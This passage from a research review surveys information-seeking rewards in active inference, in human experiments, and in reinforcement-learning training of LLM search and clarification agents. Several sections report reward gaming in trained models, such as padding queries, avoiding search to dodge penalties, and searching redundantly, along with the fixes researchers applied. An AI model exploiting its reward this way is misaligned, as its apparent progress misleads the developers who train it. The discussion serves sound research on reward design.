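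More recent work has generally made the extra assumptions explicit. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) describes how to recover information seeking from ordinary free energy by adding factors called epistemic priors to the agent's model, including one that favours actions that resolve ambiguity. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, instead requires future observations to bring a minimum amount of information. With this method, the drive to explore can switch off completely, and one setting gives the same solution as expected free energy. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives a form of active inference that does not use expected free energy.

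These results support the critics on where the information-seeking term comes from. Minimising free energy does not by itself require agents to seek information, and the formulas that do require it include an extra assumption. The term may still be useful.

### What the term does for a limited planner

Wei compared expected free energy with ideal planning on external reward. Standard active inference uses open-loop planning, so it leaves out the value of reacting to later observations. Wei showed that the epistemic term can partly compensate for this. Under certain assumptions, the upper bound on the reward the agent loses is lower with the term than without it.

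The assumptions are demanding. One is that every action the agents take brings at least 2 nats of information, but the tiger problem contains only 0.69 nats in total. A smaller limit on the loss also does not prove that the actual loss is smaller. An open-loop planner that must eventually open a door would still not listen for the tiger, because the reward for 0.27 nats at a weight of 1 is less than the penalty of 1 for listening.

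"Sophisticated" active inference accounts for how beliefs will change when it plans, as an ideal planner does, but it also adds the epistemic term, so it counts the value of information twice. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps if its inferences are exact and its preferences are infinitely strong. In that limit, the epistemic term has no influence.

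Wei also showed that the weight of the term depends on the scale of the rewards. If the preferences are $\tilde p(o) \propto \exp(\lambda R(o))$, minimising expected free energy is equivalent to maximising

$$R + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{information gain}$$

Cooper and Velasquez argue that the weight needs no tuning because both terms are in nats, but they use each task's payoffs unchanged. Dividing the tiger problem's payoffs and fee by 100, to 0.1, −1 and 0.01, doesn't change the problem. But a weight of 1 then has the effect that 100 had before, and the agent listens too long. Choosing the scale of the payoffs therefore amounts to choosing the weight.

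Their experiments do show that an information reward can help a planner that cannot look far ahead. The table compares the same planner without an information reward and with one given a weight of 1. Success means making the correct final decision, except in the inspection task, where it is the share of components diagnosed correctly.

| Task | Success without → with | Average reward without → with |
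|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.5% → 99.5% | 5.15 → 5.23 |
| Choosing tests to diagnose one of four conditions | 89.2% → 97.1% | −2.37 → −1.50 |
| Inspecting four options before taking one | 69.6% → 87.3% | 5.65 → 6.27 |
| Testing eight components for faults | 73.0% → 87.9% | −17.85 → −20.60 |

The planner looked six steps ahead in the tiger task, three in the diagnosis task and two in the task with four options. The information reward made the largest difference when the planner had to find a target among 64 squares while looking only two steps ahead, raising its success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%. Two scans leave too many squares to make any guess worthwhile, so a planner that counts only external reward has little guidance about where to scan. An information reward favours scans that narrow down the possibilities. In the inspection task, however, the planner was more accurate with the information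 reward but earned a lower total reward.

The evidence that 1 is the right weight is weaker. Cooper and Velasquez tuned the rival planners' weights for the highest success rate but then compared average reward, which may explain why those planners seemed wasteful. In the eight-rock version of a task where a robot checks rocks before collecting them, a weight of 5 earned 20.82 and a weight of 1 earned 19.57. In 100 randomly generated problems with two states, a weight of 1 came close to the best reward in 9% of them when the planner looked one step ahead, 22% with two steps and 32% with three.

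### Planning over one's own ability

A planner can also include facts about itself in the state. Xiang and Gershman (2025) use this idea in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning* to explain why people want to improve their skills. In their model, the learner values competence only because it expects competence to bring more external reward later, whereas other models give the learner an internal reward for improvement.

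At each step the learner chooses a task of difficulty $d$ and an effort $e$ between 0 and 1. With competence $c$, it receives on average

$$r = \frac{d}{1+e^{-k(ce-d)}} - \alpha e$$

Harder tasks therefore pay more but are less likely to succeed, and effort is unpleasant. Competence then grows to

$$c' = c + \beta e\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{(c-d)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

so the learner improves most by working hard on tasks that match its current ability.

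With Xiang and Gershman's settings ($k=2$, $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=2$, $\sigma=1$), a learner with a competence of 10 who makes full effort can expect a reward of 7.9 from a task of difficulty 8.5 and 6.7 from one of difficulty 9.5. A short-sighted learner would choose the easier task. But the harder one raises competence by 1.8 instead of 0.6, and higher competence increases every later reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra improvement is worth more than 7 in future reward, which more than makes up for the 1.2 lost now. Practising on the harder task, like listening in the tiger problem, gives up some reward now for more later.

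Xiang and Gershman simulated several findings from education research, such as students learning more from tasks at the right level than from tasks that are too hard. Reflective planning and a model with an internal reward for improvement both reproduced these patterns, but models that ignored the future or assumed that competence never changes did not.

To distinguish the two successful models, a reflective planner and a learner with an internal reward, Xiang and Gershman turned to a field experiment in which students who received a one-time award for perfect attendance attended less school the following month. In their simulation, all tasks above a certain difficulty gave the same reward, and easier tasks gave none. The reflective planner stopped improving once it could earn the reward, while the learner kept improving. The reflective planner also stopped pursuing distant goals when it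 gave less weight to the future, which they compare to people losing motivation after frequent bad feedback.

The comparison depends on how the paper sets up the rival model, whose internal reward is multiplied by the largest possible external reward. The paper reports that without this step the two models make almost the same predictions unless the learner values only improvement. The simulated planner also stops improving after the award, whereas the real students' attendance fell. None of the models was fitted to individual people's choices, so the simulations show that planning can produce a desire to improve without an internal reward, but not that it does so in people.

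## Rewards for information in training language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often then train it further by reinforcement learning. A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine while it works on a question. It reads the documents it gets back, may search again, and finally answers. A search, like a click in the web of cash, gathers information that is useful only later, so a search agent also faces a metalevel decision problem, in which it must decide what to look up next and when to stop and answer.

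### What the final answer does not teach

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent has to find out that the monarch was Naratheinkha, that his father was Narathu, and that Narathu was a king of the Pagan dynasty.

In the usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same question. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ for its final answer, and the program adjusts the model according to the attempt's advantage:

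$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of five attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out two weaknesses of rewarding only the final answer. A precise query and a vague one get the same credit if both attempts end in the same answer. If all five attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them, even if one attempt found Naratheinkha and Narathu and missed only the dynasty. Such groups are common early in training and on hard questions, when the model most needs guidance.

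Rewarding only the answer can also reinforce guessing. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in many of these studies lacks documents needed for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent trained on final answers still got 1,697 of those questions right at least once. On 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training probably reinforced searches that hadn't contributed to the correct answers.

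### Rewarding each step towards the right answer

Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), reward each search for how much it raises the model's probability of the correct answer. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, write the reward for turn $t$ as

$$ig_t = \pi(a^*\mid h_t) - \pi(a^*\mid h_{t-1})$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is the question plus everything in the attempt up to turn $t$, and $\pi$ is the model's probability, averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Some other descriptions use the logarithm of the probability.

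Suppose the model gives "Pagan" a probability of 0.10 before it searches, 0.12 after it finds Naratheinkha, still 0.12 after a search that returns the same page, and 0.70 after it finds Narathu. The three searches earn the increases in probability, which are 0.02, 0 and 0.58. The final answer earns the ordinary reward for correctness. Each turn also receives a discounted share of the credit for later turns, so the search that finds Naratheinkha gets some of the credit for finding Narathu.

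Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final probability minus the starting one. They are therefore differences in a potential, as in the shaping theorem. But as with the pseudo-reward for planning, the final potential is not subtracted when the agent stops. *TIPS* explicitly uses potential-based shaping, with a potential based on the probability that a separate teacher model gives to the correct answer. It raised the exact-match score (the share of answers that match the reference answer) of a model with 7 billion weights by 11.8% compared with a standard training method.

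IGPO compares each reward with the average over all turns of all attempts at a question. Chen, Zong and colleagues object that a first search starts from almost nothing, while a fifth may come after most of the useful information has been found. Their method compares each search only with others made at the same turn. It improved scores by about 1.7 points on average over earlier methods.

Subtracting the average can also flip the sign of a reward. If three searches change the probability of the correct answer by −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the average is −0.2, so the last search gets a credit of +0.1 even though it made the correct answer less likely. *LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) discards credit whose sign has flipped.

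They also measure each search differently, by replacing it and its results in the finished attempt with a placeholder and calculating how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Deleting the search that found Naratheinkha may lower that probability a lot once the rest of the chain is in place, although the search barely raised it when it happened. The method therefore credits information that is useful only in combination. However, if two searches returned the same decisive page, deleting either one changes little, so both get little credit. On seven sets of questions, the method reached an average exact-match score of 0.326, 0.053 above IGPO.

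### Real documents against random ones

The change in probability over a turn mixes the effect of the query with the effect of the reasoning around it. Liang and colleagues isolate the query by asking how much better the retrieved documents are than irrelevant ones:

$$IG_t = \log \pi(a^*\mid C^{\text{real}}_t) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi(a^*\mid C^{\text{rand},j}_t)$$

Here $C^{\text{real}}_t$ is the attempt up to and including search $t$. In each of the $N$ alternatives $C^{\text{rand},j}_t$, the program replaces the documents from that search, and the model's summary of them, with those from a search on another question. If the real documents give the answer an average probability of 0.4 per token and the random ones 0.05, the reward for the search is $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ nats. Comparing with an empty context instead worked worst, because it also differs in length and structure.

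Liang and colleagues' quantity concerns only the correct answer, and it is negative when the documents make that answer less likely. They note that it differs from Shannon's information gain, which averages over the possible answers regardless of which is correct.

The method adds the reward only to the advantages of the query's tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it reached an average exact-match score of 0.430 over seven question sets. That was 1.6 points above the best competing method that assigns credit to whole attempts, and 0.9 points above GiGPO, which compares searches made from similar situations. Each training step took about 6.4% longer.

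The reward needed several changes before it worked. If bad searches were penalised in full, the model could learn to avoid the penalty by never searching, so Liang and colleagues cut negative rewards to a tenth of their size. Removing them worked less well, because the reward then didn't distinguish a poor query from any other text.

Another failure was padding. If every token in a query receives the whole bonus, a 20-token query receives four times as much as a 5-token query that finds the same documents, so the model can increase its reward by writing longer queries. Dividing the bonus by the query's length removes this incentive. The remaining fixes deal with noise. The program ignores values between −0.5 and 0.5, which often arise when the model already knows the answer, and compresses very large ones, so a raw value of 10 counts as about 5.1.

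### What to measure and where to put the credit

Huang and colleagues separated the choice of what counts as useful information from the choice of which part of the attempt receives credit, which are usually made together. They built 14,000 questions from linked facts in Wikipedia, so they knew which passages each question required. One signal, coverage, is the share of the required facts that the agent has found so far. A stricter version counts a fact only once the agent has also found the facts it depends on.

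Suppose a search on the Burma question returns pages about Naratheinkha and Narathu, but none says that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is 2/3, because the agent has evidence for the first and third facts. The stricter signal is 1/3, because the agent can't use Narathu's dynasty until it knows he is the father. If a later search finds the missing fact, it earns the remaining 1/3 under coverage and 2/3 under the stricter signal. Both signals reward only a rise above the highest level reached so far, so finding the same page again earns nothing.

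They then either added this reward to the score for the whole attempt or assigned it to the query that earned it. Training on final answers alone gave an average F1 score of 51.25%. F1 measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference.

| Where the credit goes | Coverage | Coverage in order of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempt | 52.64 | 52.82 |
| The query that found the evidence | **54.34** | 52.96 |

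Assigning credit to the query helped most, and the gain was larger (4.81 points) on questions that require several linked facts. The stricter signal, which seems closer to how the reasoning works, did not help. It withholds credit from a search that found something necessary and gives it to a later one. The trained agent found more of the evidence, but it did not answer better from the same amount of evidence. Huang and colleagues used the test questions to guide some design decisions, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new questions.

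### The same methods under equal conditions

Across the 3,972 attempts analysed in *CIGPO* (2026), information rewards totalled 4.06 per attempt on average when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong. *CIGPO* acknowledges that part of the difference may reflect easier questions, so this correlation does not show that rewarding information makes an agent better.

Zhao and colleagues tested that more directly. They rebuilt four training methods in one system, gave them the same 9,000 training questions, and repaired the Wikipedia collection. Two of the step-level methods compare searches across attempts without measuring information. The table shows average exact-match scores in per cent. Each format is a way of writing a search request, and the familiar format appeared in the models' earlier training.

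| Model | Final answer only | IGPO | Better of the two other step-level methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, familiar format | **49.5** | 49.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, familiar format | **45.2** | 33.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, new format | 42.4 | 42.9 | **45.4** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, new format | 39.6 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, new format | **45.5** | 29.7 | 43.5 |

Rewarding only the final answer was best in three of the five cases, and IGPO beat it once, by half a point. With Qwen3-8B and the familiar format, the agent trained with IGPO made 2.99 searches per question out of a possible 4, compared with 1.72 for the agent rewarded only for answers. In a separate test of these agents, about 40% of the documents the IGPO agent retrieved overlapped with those from its earlier searches, compared with 4% for the other agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when an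 attempt fails, the rewards for information dominate the update and push the model towards searching more.

IGPO had the opposite problem with the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The agent searched only once per question. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the model's probabilities were too unreliable to measure what a search had contributed.

Repairing the document collection raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods. The IG-Search experiments also used the December 2018 version of Wikipedia, so the method's lead of 0.9 to 1.6 points is small compared with the effect of missing documents. Zhao and colleagues did not test IG-Search, the deletion method or the coverage rewards, and tested their own version of IGPO. Their results do not rule out that better-designed information rewards would help, but a new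 method's gains over published scores are weak evidence that it is better unless everything else is the same.

To avoid rewarding too many searches, some methods use the measure of information for something other than a reward. *SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide where training attempts should branch. When a search makes the correct answer much more likely, the program copies the attempt and explores a second continuation from there. When a search adds little, the program inserts a hint telling the model to work out what is missing. It hides these hints when it updates the model, so that the model learns to do without them. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise devotes more of its training attempts to promising intermediate states. Agents trained with either method mostly needed fewer searches than those trained with rival methods.

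### How internal these rewards are

The reward in IGPO is only partly intrinsic, because it depends on the probability the model gives to an answer that the trainer supplies. Wang and colleagues call it intrinsic because it comes from the model's "own belief updates". The pseudo-reward in planning, by contrast, uses only the agent's own beliefs.

The difference matters when information is misleading. Suppose an agent's probabilities for the dynasty are 0.5 for Pagan, 0.3 for Toungoo and 0.2 for Konbaung, so it would answer Pagan. A good document raises the probability of Pagan to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.1 each. A misleading one raises Toungoo to 0.8 instead.

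| Reward | Good document | Misleading document |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the correct answer | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Fall in entropy (nats) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Pseudo-reward, if a correct answer is worth 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The misleading document earns a pseudo-reward because, under the agent's new beliefs, switching to Toungoo raises its chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.8. Only the reward that uses the answer key penalises the error. A model trained with the key therefore can't increase its reward by becoming confidently wrong, as any learner that relies on its own beliefs could.

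However, the trainer needs a known answer for every question. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* lists this as a limitation for open-ended tasks, where many answers may be acceptable or none definitive. Some rewards called information gain do not involve beliefs. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, define information gain as the overlap between the retrieved text and the correct answer. This reward and the coverage rewards are external rather than internal.

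### Rewards that need no answer key

The simplest substitute for an answer key is the model's own agreement or certainty. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025) describes both kinds of reward. Test-time reinforcement learning treats the most common answer among several attempts as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. If five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, it rewards them and penalises the three correct attempts. Intuitor rewards certainty, measured by how far the model's predictions for each token are from treating all tokens as equally likely. The paper examines the limits of such methods in weak base models, where a majority is least likely to be right. People who learn from their own confidence without feedback can also reinforce their mistakes.

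Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, measure information by its effect on what the agent does next. After each action the agent receives feedback $o_t$, such as a user's reply or the output of a tool. The reward for the action compares the probability of the agent's actual next action with and without that feedback:

$$r^{\text{info}}_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi(y_k\mid h_t,o_t,y_{<k}) - \log\pi(y_k\mid h_t,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big]$$

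The next action consists of the $L$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, $h_t$ is the history before the feedback, and $\varnothing$ is a placeholder meaning that no information was found. Suppose a user wants a flight next week, the agent asks where the user will leave from, and the reply is Lisbon. If the agent then searches for flights from Lisbon, and the average probability of the tokens in that request is 0.5 with the reply and 0.05 without it, the reward for the question is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, computed without an answer key.

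Kong and colleagues add this reward to the one for completing the task, with a weight proportional to

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of task rewards within a group of attempts and $T$ is a constant. When all attempts do equally well or badly, $g$ is 0.5. When $\sigma$ is three times $T$, $g$ is about 0.05, and the task reward takes over. The reward for information thus counts most in the groups that would otherwise teach nothing. In tests on finding out what users want, writing code with them and using tools for them, the method did 14% to 16% better than other GRPO-based methods.

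Their theory includes a lower bound on the information an agent needs. If a user has one of $M$ equally likely goals and the agent must identify it with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rewards over the conversation must add up on average to at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta\log(M-1)$$

where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. For eight goals and a 10% chance of error, this is 1.56 nats. The proof averages over all the feedback that the agent might have received, while the program uses one fixed placeholder and divides by the length of the action, so the bound applies to the actual reward only approximately.

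The bound also does not measure the quality of the information. Feedback that makes the agent's next action worse is rewarded as much as feedback that improves it, and an agent could in principle collect the reward by asking for details and repeating them. The task reward has to correct for this. Kong and colleagues found that high values were concentrated on steps relevant to the task.

### Rewards for asking good questions

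A language model often needs information that only the user has. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The seven models they tested asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of such requests, and larger models did no better. The researchers suggest that the usual training discourages asking because it rewards direct answers.

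To train models to ask, they took complete requests, recorded each goal and detail, and deleted some of them. A simulated user knows the complete request and reveals a missing item only in reply to a question about it. The program can then count what each question uncovers. The reward for a question has two parts:

$$R = Q + \alpha\min(|\Delta|,\delta_{\max})$$

Here $|\Delta|$ is the number of missing items that the question recovers, up to a limit of $\delta_{\max}$. $Q$ estimates how well conversations turn out from that point on, by averaging the quality of the final answers, minus a penalty for each turn, over possible continuations that the researchers generated in advance. If someone asks for a laptop recommendation, a question that covers both the budget and the intended use earns twice the immediate reward of one about the budget alone. Including $Q$ avoids the mistake of the one-step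 value of computation, because a question that recovers little can still earn credit for making later questions more useful.

A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for and obtained missing information on more than 88% of vague requests, without asking unnecessary questions about complete ones. The simulated user always answers relevant questions correctly and never loses patience, which may not be true of real users.

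Most other work on this problem also relies on knowing what information is missing. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) hides some background sentences and rewards a question if the answer draws on any of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the model propose several questions, simulates a reply to each, and rewards the questions whose replies shift the model's log-probabilities most in the right direction. Mo and colleagues reward the decision to ask, giving 1 for asking or declining to answer when the situation calls for it and −0.5 for the wrong choice, which discourages needless questions.

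*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) identifies another problem with having the model in training score its own questions. Each update changes the scoring, so the reward can rise without the questions improving. The paper therefore uses a frozen copy of a model to calculate how much each reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The same objection applies to IGPO and IG-Search, which use the probabilities of the model being trained.

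### Rewards for steps of thinking

A model can also benefit from working something out without looking anything up. Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training them on final answers has the same weakness as it does in search, because good and bad steps get the same reward.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, divide the reasoning into parts that a grader can score. The model first lists the knowledge the problem requires, then writes a plan, then works through it, and may go back to recover something it missed. The reward for an attempt is

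$$R = \frac{k+r}{n} + a(1-\lambda s) + c$$

where $n$ is the number of necessary pieces of knowledge, $k$ is how many the model listed at the start and $r$ how many it recovered later. The grader scores how closely the reasoning followed the plan as $a$, between 0 and 1, and sets $s$ to 1 if the model took a shortcut around its own plan. The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.3, and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

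Because the three terms have equal weight, training can favour an attempt that gets the answer wrong over one that gets it right. An attempt that covers four of five pieces of knowledge, follows its plan closely ($a = 0.9$) and gets the answer wrong earns 0.8 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.7. One that covers a single piece of knowledge, half follows its plan, takes a shortcut and gets the answer right earns only 0.2 + 0.35 + 1 = 1.55.

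The reward improved results on ten sets of questions in science and medicine. A model with 9 billion weights scored 64.6% on average before this training, 65.0% after training on correctness alone, and 67.6% with the full reward. On mathematics and logic, which were not part of the training, it improved by 2.4 points to 75.1%. Despite its name, the reward comes from outside the agent. GPT-5.1 wrote the lists of necessary knowledge for about 32,000 training examples, and a much larger model did the grading. The reward is also given only at the end, for the whole attempt, so it does not credit individual steps as the pseudo-reward does.

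### How well models ration their thinking

Rewards for better thinking would matter less if models already chose well what to think about. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* by giving models exams. A model saw 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, with the points for each, and chose how to divide a fixed number of reasoning tokens among them. The table shows how strongly the tokens spent on a question correlated with three of its features, averaged over seven models.

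| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and put less and less effort into later ones, regardless of how many points they were worth. As the exams got longer, the models left more questions untouched. The five models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams and 40% in the long ones. The other two models were versions of DeepSeek-V4. When told to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions with more points. The study did not include the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may do better.

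These models devote more effort to hard questions, but apparently only because they keep going once they are inside one. They show little sign of estimating in advance what further thought would be worth. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, add that estimate from outside. They train a small attachment to a reasoning model to forecast the probability of a correct answer after $t$ more tokens of thought. The model continues only if the expected improvement exceeds the price of the tokens:

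$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R - R_{\text{best}},\,0)\big] - \lambda t > 0$$

where $R$ is the reward for the answer after more thought, $R_{\text{best}}$ is that of the best answer so far, and $\lambda$ is the price per token. This is a value of computation for a whole stretch of thinking. Suppose the best answer so far counts as 0.6 and 2,000 more tokens carry a price of 0.2. If the forecast chance of a correct answer is 70%, the expected improvement is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the model continues. If the chance is 45%, the improvement is 0.18 and it stops.

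On four sets of mathematics problems, stopping in this way used up to 26% less computation than a fixed limit on length, at the same accuracy. The forecaster needs known answers only during training, so the finished system can estimate the value of its own further thinking without them. Zabounidis and colleagues use the forecast only to control the model, not as a reward for training it.

On longer tasks, an agent has to decide which earlier work to build on, what to check and when to start again. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave these decisions to a separate language model, the controller, which repeats a fixed cycle. It updates its account of what the work has established so far, proposes next steps, judges which one is worth taking given the remaining budget, and assigns that step to other models. The controller judges value by following instructions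 in ordinary language, and is not trained or rewarded for these judgements.

On a test in which agents reconstruct computer programs, the system passed 71.5% of checks on average with GPT-5.5. With the same model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 58.0%, and a version of the system that chose each step in a single call passed 63.7%. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system's advantage over Anthropic's own coding agent was smaller, 67.2% against 65.5%. The controller's calls use the same budget as the work itself, and this overhead could outweigh the benefit when the budget was small.

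## Why people seek information, useful or not

People often look up information that helps them make decisions, but they also keep checking for exam results they can no longer change. To find out whether people want information for its usefulness or for its own sake, researchers control what participants can do with it.

### The price of learning about an option

In 2014 Robert Wilson and colleagues devised the Horizon Task, which measures how much reward people will give up to learn more about an option. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. In each game the player chooses between two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average, which is higher for one machine than for the other. The first four plays are forced. In some games the player has to try each machine twice, and in others one machine once and the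 other three times. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times.

The forced plays solve a measurement problem. Left to themselves, people play the better-looking machine more often and so learn more about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they like a machine for its payouts or for what they know about it. The forced plays separate the two, so the first free choice shows how people weigh them. The probability of choosing the left machine is

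$$p(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta R + A\,\Delta I + B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is how many more points the left machine has given on average. $\Delta I$ is 1 if the player has tried the left machine once and the right one three times, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both have been tried twice. $B$ is any habit of choosing the left side, and $\sigma$ is how random the choices are. The information bonus $A$ is the number of points a player will give up to try the lesser-known machine. If that machine has given 6 points less on average and $\sigma$ is 8, a player with no bonus chooses it 37% of the time, and a player with a bonus of 6 chooses it half the time.

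Across 46 people, the bonus was larger with six free choices than with one. Choices also became more random, which can lead people to try the less familiar machine too.

### Why the bonus looks like a means to an end

A simple case shows why the number of remaining choices matters. Suppose a familiar machine pays 50 and an unfamiliar one pays either 40 or 56, with equal probability. A single try of the unfamiliar machine reveals which.

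| Free choices left | Stay with the familiar machine | Try the unfamiliar one first | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | −2 |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| 6 | 300 | 313 | 13 |

Trying the unfamiliar option loses 2 points on average, but what the player learns is worth 3 points for every later choice. With only one choice left, the information is worth nothing. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore uses single-choice games as a baseline for how much a person likes or dislikes unfamiliar options in general. Only the increase above that baseline in longer games can reflect the usefulness of the information, because a liking for information as such would add the same amount to both kinds of game.

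A similar task with apples instead of slot machines gave the same result. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, people who could pick six apples in a row started with less familiar trees more often than people who could pick only one, even when those trees had produced worse apples. The effect did not differ significantly between the three age groups.

Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested the Horizon Task more severely. They had 175 people do three slot-machine tasks twice, six weeks apart. The information bonus rose with the number of choices in both sessions, but the size of a person's increase in the first session poorly predicted its size in the second (reliability 0.30, where 1 is perfect consistency). The increase was also nearly unrelated to exploration in the other two tasks.

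People barely favoured the lesser-known machine in games with six choices, and they avoided it in games with a single choice. The increase in the bonus came mostly from that avoidance, so having more choices ahead seems to weaken a dislike of the unknown more than it creates a desire for it. This does not undermine the instrumental reading, because people still valued information more when they could use it.

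In Witte and colleagues' games, trying the lesser-known machine never changed which machine looked better, so exploring brought no benefit. With a set of payouts from an earlier study, exploring improved people's estimate in only 9.3% of the relevant games. People seem to follow a rule of thumb that information is worth more when there is time to use it, without checking whether the particular information is useful. Witte and colleagues used half the original number of games and did not display past payouts, which may have made their version of the task noisier.

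### Paying for news that changes nothing

In other experiments, the information has no use. In Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, participants played a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. After the computer had determined the result, participants waited while five cards turned over, one every three seconds, and they could choose which of two sets of cards to watch. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss, while in the other set the colours meant nothing. Watching the informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only from a win.

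People chose the informative cards well over half the time when the cards were free, and sometimes even when they had to pay. Across all rounds, the 40 people in the first experiment watched the informative cards 44% of the time and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings to do so.

The rate of paid choices was significantly above zero at every fee, but this is a weak test, because a rate can't fall below zero and any slip of the finger raises it. The comparison of models is stronger because it allowed for slips. A model in which people dislike uncertainty fitted 37 of the 40 participants better than one in which they care only about money. Boredom is another possible explanation, since people might stop watching meaningless cards and enjoy the wait less. To keep everyone watching, Bennett and colleagues occasionally showed a white X, and participants lost a dollar if they didn't respond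 within 1.5 seconds. Participants responded equally well with both sets of cards.

In addition to giving up money, participants have accepted physical effort and pain for early news of a fixed result, according to *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* (2023). In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), people accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials to learn the outcome of a coin flip immediately. They were more willing when more money was at stake and when the two possible prizes were further apart, although the news was always useless. *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making* (2023) found that people also take more risks when gambling if they know they will get such information afterwards.

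### A dislike of waiting in uncertainty

Bennett and colleagues' model reduces the value of every moment that a person spends uncertain:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s)\Big[R + V(s')\,e^{-kH(s')}\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the set of cards seen so far, $s'$ is the state after the next card, $R$ is any money received on the way, $H$ is the entropy of the result in bits, and $k$ is how much the person dislikes uncertainty. When $k = 0$, the person cares only about money.

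Suppose $k$ is 0.1. The meaningless cards leave the full bit of uncertainty in place through all five cards, which reduces the lottery's value from its average payout of 10 cents to 6.1 cents. The informative cards reduce the uncertainty gradually, to an average of 0.90 bits after the first card, 0.61 after the third and none after the fifth, so the lottery is worth 7.7 cents. This person would pay up to about 4 cents out of a 20-cent win for the informative cards, so they would buy them for 3 cents but not for 5.

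The formula works for prizes but makes a strange prediction for losses. It multiplies the value of an uncertain state by a number below 1, which makes an expected loss seem smaller, so someone facing only losses would prefer to remain uncertain. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty instead would avoid this.

Bennett and colleagues also point out that a bonus for information predicts the same choices as a penalty for uncertainty. This is true only if the bonus depends on when the information arrives. Everyone learns the result in the end, so both sets of cards remove exactly 1 bit of uncertainty by the end of the round. A fixed bonus per bit would be the same for either set and could not explain why people want the result early.

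### The pleasure of looking forward

Economists have long noted that people enjoy waiting for something good, such as a holiday (savouring), and suffer while waiting for something bad (dread). *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (Iigaya, Story and colleagues, 2016) uses these feelings to explain why people want early news, without assuming that information is valuable in itself.

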